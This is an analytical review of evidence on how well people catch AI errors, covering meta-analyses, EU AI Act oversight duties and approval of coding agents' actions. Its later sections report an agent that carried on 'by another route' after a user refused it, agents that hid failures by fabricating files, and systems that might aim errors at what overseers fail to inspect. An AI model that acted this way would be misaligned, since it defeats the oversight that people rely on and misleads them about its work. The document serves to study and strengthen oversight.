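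Only the kidney diagnosis, question answering and fact-checking rows have an AI more accurate than the people checking it, natural errors, and figures for both kinds of mistake. In all three, people fell short of the break-even ratio. Review raised accuracy for the second readers and the code assertions, but a quarter of the outputs were wrong in the first case and half in the second.

### Pooled results

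*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each effect size is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, puts results from different tasks on a common scale.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The combinations still did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). They did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but better than the person alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

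The meta-analysis covers an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which two tasks illustrate the split. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people overturned four more correct AI verdicts than wrong ones per 100 reviews. If they fixed 10 of the AI's 27 mistakes, for example, they must have overturned 14 of its 73 correct verdicts. In the bird task, they fixed 17 more mistakes per 100 than they introduced, so they must have fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. The break-even ratio was 2.7 for both tasks, and only the people classifying birds exceeded it.

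Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if they weren't. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and someone who ignores the AI scores the same as a person working alone. That score matches the better of the two when the person is stronger, but falls well below it when the AI is stronger.

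These averages hide large differences between experiments. They also provide little information about rare, serious failures, as a referee objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The included studies go up only to June 2023, so few involve chatbots.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since covered generative AI. Its October 2026 release includes 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, human-AI combinations again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The effect shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded. The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap and the tasks differ, so the comparison is not evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

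AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the new analysis. An auditing agent from a different model family found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, though it agreed with only 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The researchers' own checks were similarly small.

### What feedback might change

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026; first released as a preprint in December 2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such experiments give people little chance to learn. In their reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, the typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers as they went along.

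The table shows *g* relative to the better of the person and the AI, with 95% credible intervals.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback may let people learn which explanations to believe. But both estimates with feedback are consistent with no gain, and no study randomly varied whether people received it. The supplement by Berger, Burton and colleagues implies that the results combining feedback with explanations come from at most four papers.

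The evidence on feedback is mixed. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study got feedback after every question and outperformed the model, but those in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments became less willing to use a model after seeing its mistakes. In practice, many reviewers, such as screening radiologists and bail judges, rarely get prompt feedback.

### The size of the accuracy gap

A large gap between the AI and its reviewers leaves more correct outputs to spoil, so one might expect it to explain the differences between cases. Four experiments with nearly equal gaps allow a rough test. The last column shows how far the AI's help moved people from their own score towards the AI's:

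share of gap closed = (people with AI − people alone) / (AI alone − people alone)

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Fake hotel reviews (Cabrera and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Fact-checking with explanations (Si and colleagues) | 59% | 78% | 74% | 79% |
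| Questions about long stories (Bowman and colleagues) | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 154% |

The share of the gap that people closed ranges from almost none to well over 100%, where they outscored the AI, so the size of the gap explains little here. The comparison is crude, because the scores measure different things and the last row includes only four people. But Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and their physicians closed 58% or 83% of a 12-point gap, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. Their system received the whole case and commented on disagreements, so how people use the AI seems to matter more than how far ahead it is.

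Whether the human or the AI is more accurate on average still matters a great deal. The pooled results support that much, as does the success of second readers who were more accurate than the AI they checked.

### Information that only the reviewer has

The child-welfare hotline best supports this explanation, because staff could see records that the faulty score had missed. The few bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have made good use of facts it left out.

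However, most bail judges had the same kinds of extra facts and did worse than the algorithm. Earlier images may also have misled mammogram readers. For chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the patient's history made the algorithm's predictions more useful. Extra information can help people catch errors, but they also have to know which facts matter.

People don't always need information that the system lacks to detect its errors. An amateur Go player who knows that KataGo can misjudge rings of stones can recognise the mistake from the same board position that KataGo has as input.

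### The cost of checking an answer

People who were good at catching a stronger system's errors often had an easy way to check its answers. Bowman and colleagues' participants could look up quotations in the story, Google DeepMind's raters could search for a claim, and hotline staff could open the county's records. By contrast, a radiologist cannot order a biopsy for every patient whose scan shows a faint shadow.

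Code assertions do not fit this explanation well. Each was about one result of a short function, which a programmer could work out by hand, yet programmers missed half of the wrong ones. An easy check also doesn't help if people skip it, as most of Kim and colleagues' participants did with the links to sources. None of these studies varied how much effort checking took while holding the rest of the task constant, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive but indirect.

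### Whether the reviewer judged first

Two cases suggest that it helps people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. Radiologists in Germany's mammography programme found extra cancers through alerts that appeared only after they had given their own verdict. In the kidney trial, almost nobody abandoned a correct first diagnosis because of a wrong AI suggestion.

But the physicians in the kidney trial also kept about half of the wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected, so judging first may also lead people to keep their mistakes. Direct comparisons of the two orders show only small differences. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's output first. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists followed altered recommendations about as often in either order.

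The meta-analyses do not settle whether it makes a difference if people judge before seeing the AI's output. According to a reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues, 114 of the 370 effect sizes came from setups where people judged first, and 236 from setups where they saw the AI's output while deciding. The reanalysis gives no separate results for the two arrangements.

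### Trusting too much and too little

The same group of people can accept many of an AI's wrong outputs and reject many of its correct ones. They may make both mistakes because they have trouble telling the wrong outputs from the correct ones. A general tendency to trust the AI too much or too little would explain only one of the two.

The radiologists with CheXpert gave its predictions too little weight, yet its uncertain predictions still misled them because they counted twice the evidence that both they and the algorithm had used. They did lower their estimates when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent. This rules out one explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists were willing to raise their estimates but not lower them, perhaps for fear of liability.

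People in other cases also had trouble telling the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrating readers dismissed the AI's correct flags for cancers that the original readers had not found about as often as they dismissed its false alarms. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's suggestions raised physicians' agreement with wrong suggestions about as much as with correct ones.

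A simple model shows what a general call for more or less trust can achieve. Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of doubt about each output and rejects those above a threshold. Doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for correct and wrong outputs, but its average is one standard deviation higher for wrong ones. In 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI with 80% accuracy, the results are:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected (of 200) | Correct outputs spoiled (of 800) | Change in correct answers |
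|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60 | 51 | +9 |
| In between | 100 | 127 | −27 |
| Sceptical | 140 | 254 | −114 |
| Better discrimination | 140 | 56 | +84 |

The trusting and sceptical reviewers are equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones and differ only in their threshold. The sceptical reviewer catches 80 more errors but spoils 203 more correct outputs. In the last row, doubt about wrong outputs is two standard deviations higher on average, so the reviewer catches as many errors as the sceptical one and spoils far fewer correct outputs.

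Changing the threshold can still be worthwhile. In this model, a sceptical reviewer would do better by trusting the AI more, and a trusting one should become more sceptical if missed errors do enough harm. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which describes an experiment on AI recommendations, suggests that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. Telling them how accurate it is might therefore correct a badly chosen threshold.

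Reviewers may also be better at spotting one kind of error than another. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that follow-up scans supported radiologists more often when they diagnosed a blood clot the AI had not flagged than when they rejected one it had flagged. Follow-up scans are an imperfect check, but the difference suggests that telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, in both cases would suit one kind of override better than the other.

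As the AI improves, the best threshold rises. If the AI in the model were 99% accurate and the reviewer's discrimination stayed at one standard deviation, the reviewer would get the most answers right by overriding almost nothing.

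## Human review as a safeguard

European law will require high-risk AI systems to have human overseers, even if the systems are more accurate than the people overseeing them.

### What the law requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

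The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

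Article 14 mentions automation bias but not automation neglect, and it sets no minimum catch rate or maximum rate of wrongful overrides. The word "effectively" might imply that review has to improve results, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough.

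These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

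### Whether the duty protects anyone

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that these requirements can make matters worse. Of the 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress the discretion of the official using the algorithm, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

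Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and neither explanations nor training solves the problem. He also argues that a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the official who used it, not on the managers who chose it or the vendors who built it.

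One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

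Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. By that figure, an investigator who rejected every match would nearly always have been right. Green's point about blame therefore applies even when the AI is much less accurate than its reviewers.

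The evidence on more accurate systems largely supports the first part of Green's argument, but there are exceptions. He cites one himself, the hotline staff who overrode many wrong scores. He also claims that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That may be true of a forecast about a defendant, but not of a factual claim that anyone can look up.

Human review also has purposes besides accuracy, such as accountability, since someone has to answer for each decision. Holding a reviewer accountable is fair only if they could have prevented the mistake. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, list four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job well. An official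 who has 15 seconds per case is responsible for the decisions but probably doesn't know enough to recognise a risk.

Another purpose of human review is to let people challenge decisions about themselves. Their appeals also direct reviewers to cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 95% right. If 40% of the 500 people who got wrong decisions appeal, along with 2% of the other 9,500, reviewers see 200 wrong decisions and 190 correct ones. The break-even ratio falls from 19 to just under 1. People who appeal may also supply facts that the AI lacked. Green objects that appeals come after the harm, and that many people do not know they can appeal or cannot afford to.

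Rare, severe errors can justify human review even when it lowers average accuracy, but only if reviewers catch those errors. Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks, which helped the hotline staff but not most of the bail judges.

Green proposes that a government agency adopt an algorithm only after it has shown evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works, and has then obtained public approval. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight, but they also judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They would add people who look for problems across many cases, such as developers who watch for falling accuracy. Green's criticism concerns people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, so it does not apply to this kind of monitoring.

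### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents may edit files, run commands and send messages. Many need the user's permission for certain steps, so the user reviews proposed actions instead of answers. A wrong action can do immediate harm, such as deleting a database, whereas a wrong answer usually does no harm until someone relies on it.

A request for approval may not contain the information needed to judge it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a report and an hour later asks to email the report to a supplier. The email looks routine to anyone who has forgotten what is in the report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically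 because users had turned off approval requests. In 31, the requests gave users too little information, for example by showing a short command that ran a long script.

The most detailed figures on approvals come from Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The 97% approval rate is not in itself evidence of careless review, because most requests are probably harmless. If 99% of them were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

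Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated classifier that judged the same commands. The published counts imply the following:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
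| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They added little to the classifier, catching 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

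These results have limits. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had replaced most permission requests with the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands, so nobody can apply the break-even formula. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

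Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approving an agent's actions makes people worse at reviewing them. Frequent requests tire users, who begin to approve without reading. Users also get less practice at the underlying work and lose track of what the agent is doing. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim, which weakens scrutiny further.

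The fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue, at least within a session. The claim about lost skills is based on studies of other uses of AI and on developers' accounts of their own work. The training loop is plausible because training on human approval made wrong answers harder to catch in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. However, Mitchell and her co-authors do not show that this loop has occurred with deployed agents.

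They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is reason to doubt that people will adapt unaided, but it does not rule out adaptation with better training or tools.

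Refusing an agent's request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set.

Standing rules can reduce the number of approval requests, but a rule set in advance may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. According to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything.

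### Errors aimed at the reviewer

Gaube and colleagues note that people increasingly regard human oversight as a critical, and perhaps final, safeguard against the dangers of AI. Most of the experiments cannot show how well human oversight would work against the worst of those dangers, because the AI's errors were unrelated to what the reviewer was likely to miss. For example, an AI that reads mammograms misses a cancer because the cancer is faint, not because the radiologist is likely to miss it too.

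The distinction matters because a catch rate is an average over different kinds of error:

overall catch rate = sum of (share of errors of each kind × catch rate for that kind)

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of a system's easier errors and 5% of its harder ones. If 80% of the errors are easier and 20% are harder, reviewers catch 41% overall. If all the errors were harder, equally careful reviewers would catch 5%.

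Training on human approval could cause such a shift even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A more capable system might also predict what its overseers are unlikely to inspect and misbehave there. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. The attacks on KataGo show that a system trained against a particular opponent can find weaknesses that years of ordinary use did not reveal.

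Other evidence weakens the inference. Wen and colleagues used small models and gave reviewers little time. The models' errors were also much less misleading when training rewarded correct answers instead of approval. KataGo's attacker received the result of every game it played, whereas an AI system at work may get little information about which errors its reviewers miss. Its overseers can also change what they check without warning.

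A low catch rate can still offer some protection against a system that has to misbehave repeatedly. If reviewers catch each harmful action with probability *c*, independently of the others, then over *n* actions:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At the testers' rate of 13.6%, reviewers would catch at least one of ten harmful actions about 77% of the time, assuming the chance of catching each action is independent of the others. It may not be, since a system that keeps to one blind spot could escape notice every time. Catching one of the ten helps if it leads people to shut the system down and investigate, but if a single action can do irreversible damage, reviewers have only a 13.6% chance of catching it.

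Reviewers' catch rates for ordinary errors therefore probably overstate how often they would catch errors that a system tailored to get past them, but the experiments do not show by how much. The closest evidence comes from the small deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used. Laypeople usually recognised manipulative chatbots in these datasets but were wrong more often than right about sabotage by AI agents.

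### Measuring a review process

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Someone must remove any missed canary before it does harm.

The number needed depends on the precision required. For a catch rate *c* and a margin of error *m*, at 95% confidence:

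number of errors = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

The number of errors needed is largest when *c* is 0.5. With a margin of 10 percentage points, it is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. An organisation that relied on natural errors would need about 9,600 cases to collect 96 errors if the AI made one in every 100 cases. It would also have to establish the right answer in every case to know which outputs were wrong.

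Planting 96 errors in 1,000 cases would be much quicker, but it would raise the error rate from 1% to more than 10%, which might make reviewers more alert. Planting one error in every 100 cases would only double the error rate. That would again take about 9,600 cases, but the organisation would need to know the truth in advance only for the 96 errors it planted, and reviewers could continue their normal work. The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. Estimating each of ten reviewers' catch rates to the same precision would take about 960 planted errors.

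Catches are only half of the measurement. The organisation also needs a random sample of outputs that it has confirmed are correct, to see how many of them reviewers spoil. Because wrongful overrides are usually rarer than catches, this sample has to be larger. Suppose reviewers correct 38 of 96 planted errors (40%, give or take 10 points) and spoil 20 of 2,000 correct outputs (1%, give or take about 0.4 points). The comparison with the AI alone is then:

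| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 cases | Result of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 (15 to 25) | 9.5 (5 to 14) | More accurate |
| 99% | 4 (3 to 5) | 9.9 (5.5 to 14) | Less accurate |

These rough estimates are enough to decide whether review raises accuracy, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The system's own past errors are good ones to plant. To learn how often reviewers would catch errors designed to get past them, the organisation could ask someone who knows their habits to choose the errors, and report that catch rate separately.

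Counting how often reviewers disagree with the AI is a poor way to measure whether they catch its errors. Green describes European and British guidance under which decisions may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose an organisation responds by requiring reviewers to override 5% of the yes-or-no outputs of a system that is 99% accurate. In 1,000 cases the system makes 10 errors, so at least 40 of the 50 overrides will be wrong.

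Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and whether they ask for more evidence. They warn that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure instead of on the job.

### Which measures have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for selective review, in which people concentrate on the cases most likely to need them. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, software selected which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and radiologists did much less reading without any increase in interval cancers. The software also marked suspicious areas, which may have contributed to this result.

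Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a warning system flags 500 outputs that include 60 of those errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs would fix 24 of the flagged outputs and spoil 22, a net gain of 2. If the same person reviewed everything, they would fix 40 outputs and spoil 495. But reviewing only the flagged outputs would miss the 40 errors that weren't flagged, so it makes sense to check a random sample of the rest too. Selective review also needs a signal that shows where people can help, and the confidence of language models often failed to provide one.

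Selective review may also keep reviewers more attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study rather than an experiment on people, treats attention as limited, so a reviewer who gets five requests a day may catch a harmful action that someone who gets 500 would miss. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

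There is good evidence that adversarial testing finds serious errors that ordinary use misses. There is less evidence that developers can then remove the underlying weakness, since new attacks beat each of the defended Go programs. Anthropic reports partial success with its classifier, which it strengthened after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

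Machine-checked proofs give the most certain results, but a proof that a program meets its specification cannot show that the specification describes what the user wanted. Proofs rank below adversarial testing here because few of the tasks allow them and none of the experiments tested whether they help human reviewers.

The evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is mixed. Both Green and Mitchell et al. recommend it, citing experiments in which it reduced over-reliance. But it may lead people to stick with their own mistakes, as in the kidney trial. The most promising version is probably an alert that appears only after the reviewer has decided, as in German breast screening.

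The authority to stop a system has the least direct evidence behind it, because none of the experiments tested it. It is still necessary, because a reviewer who notices a danger cannot prevent it without the power to intervene. Stopping a system also requires less knowledge than correcting it, because the reviewer does not need to know the right answer. If a needless stop costs $100 and a harmful action would cost $100,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%.

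That calculation helps only if the reviewer notices something wrong in time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents save checkpoints so that users can undo mistakes they approved without noticing. Prior approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential data to an outsider.
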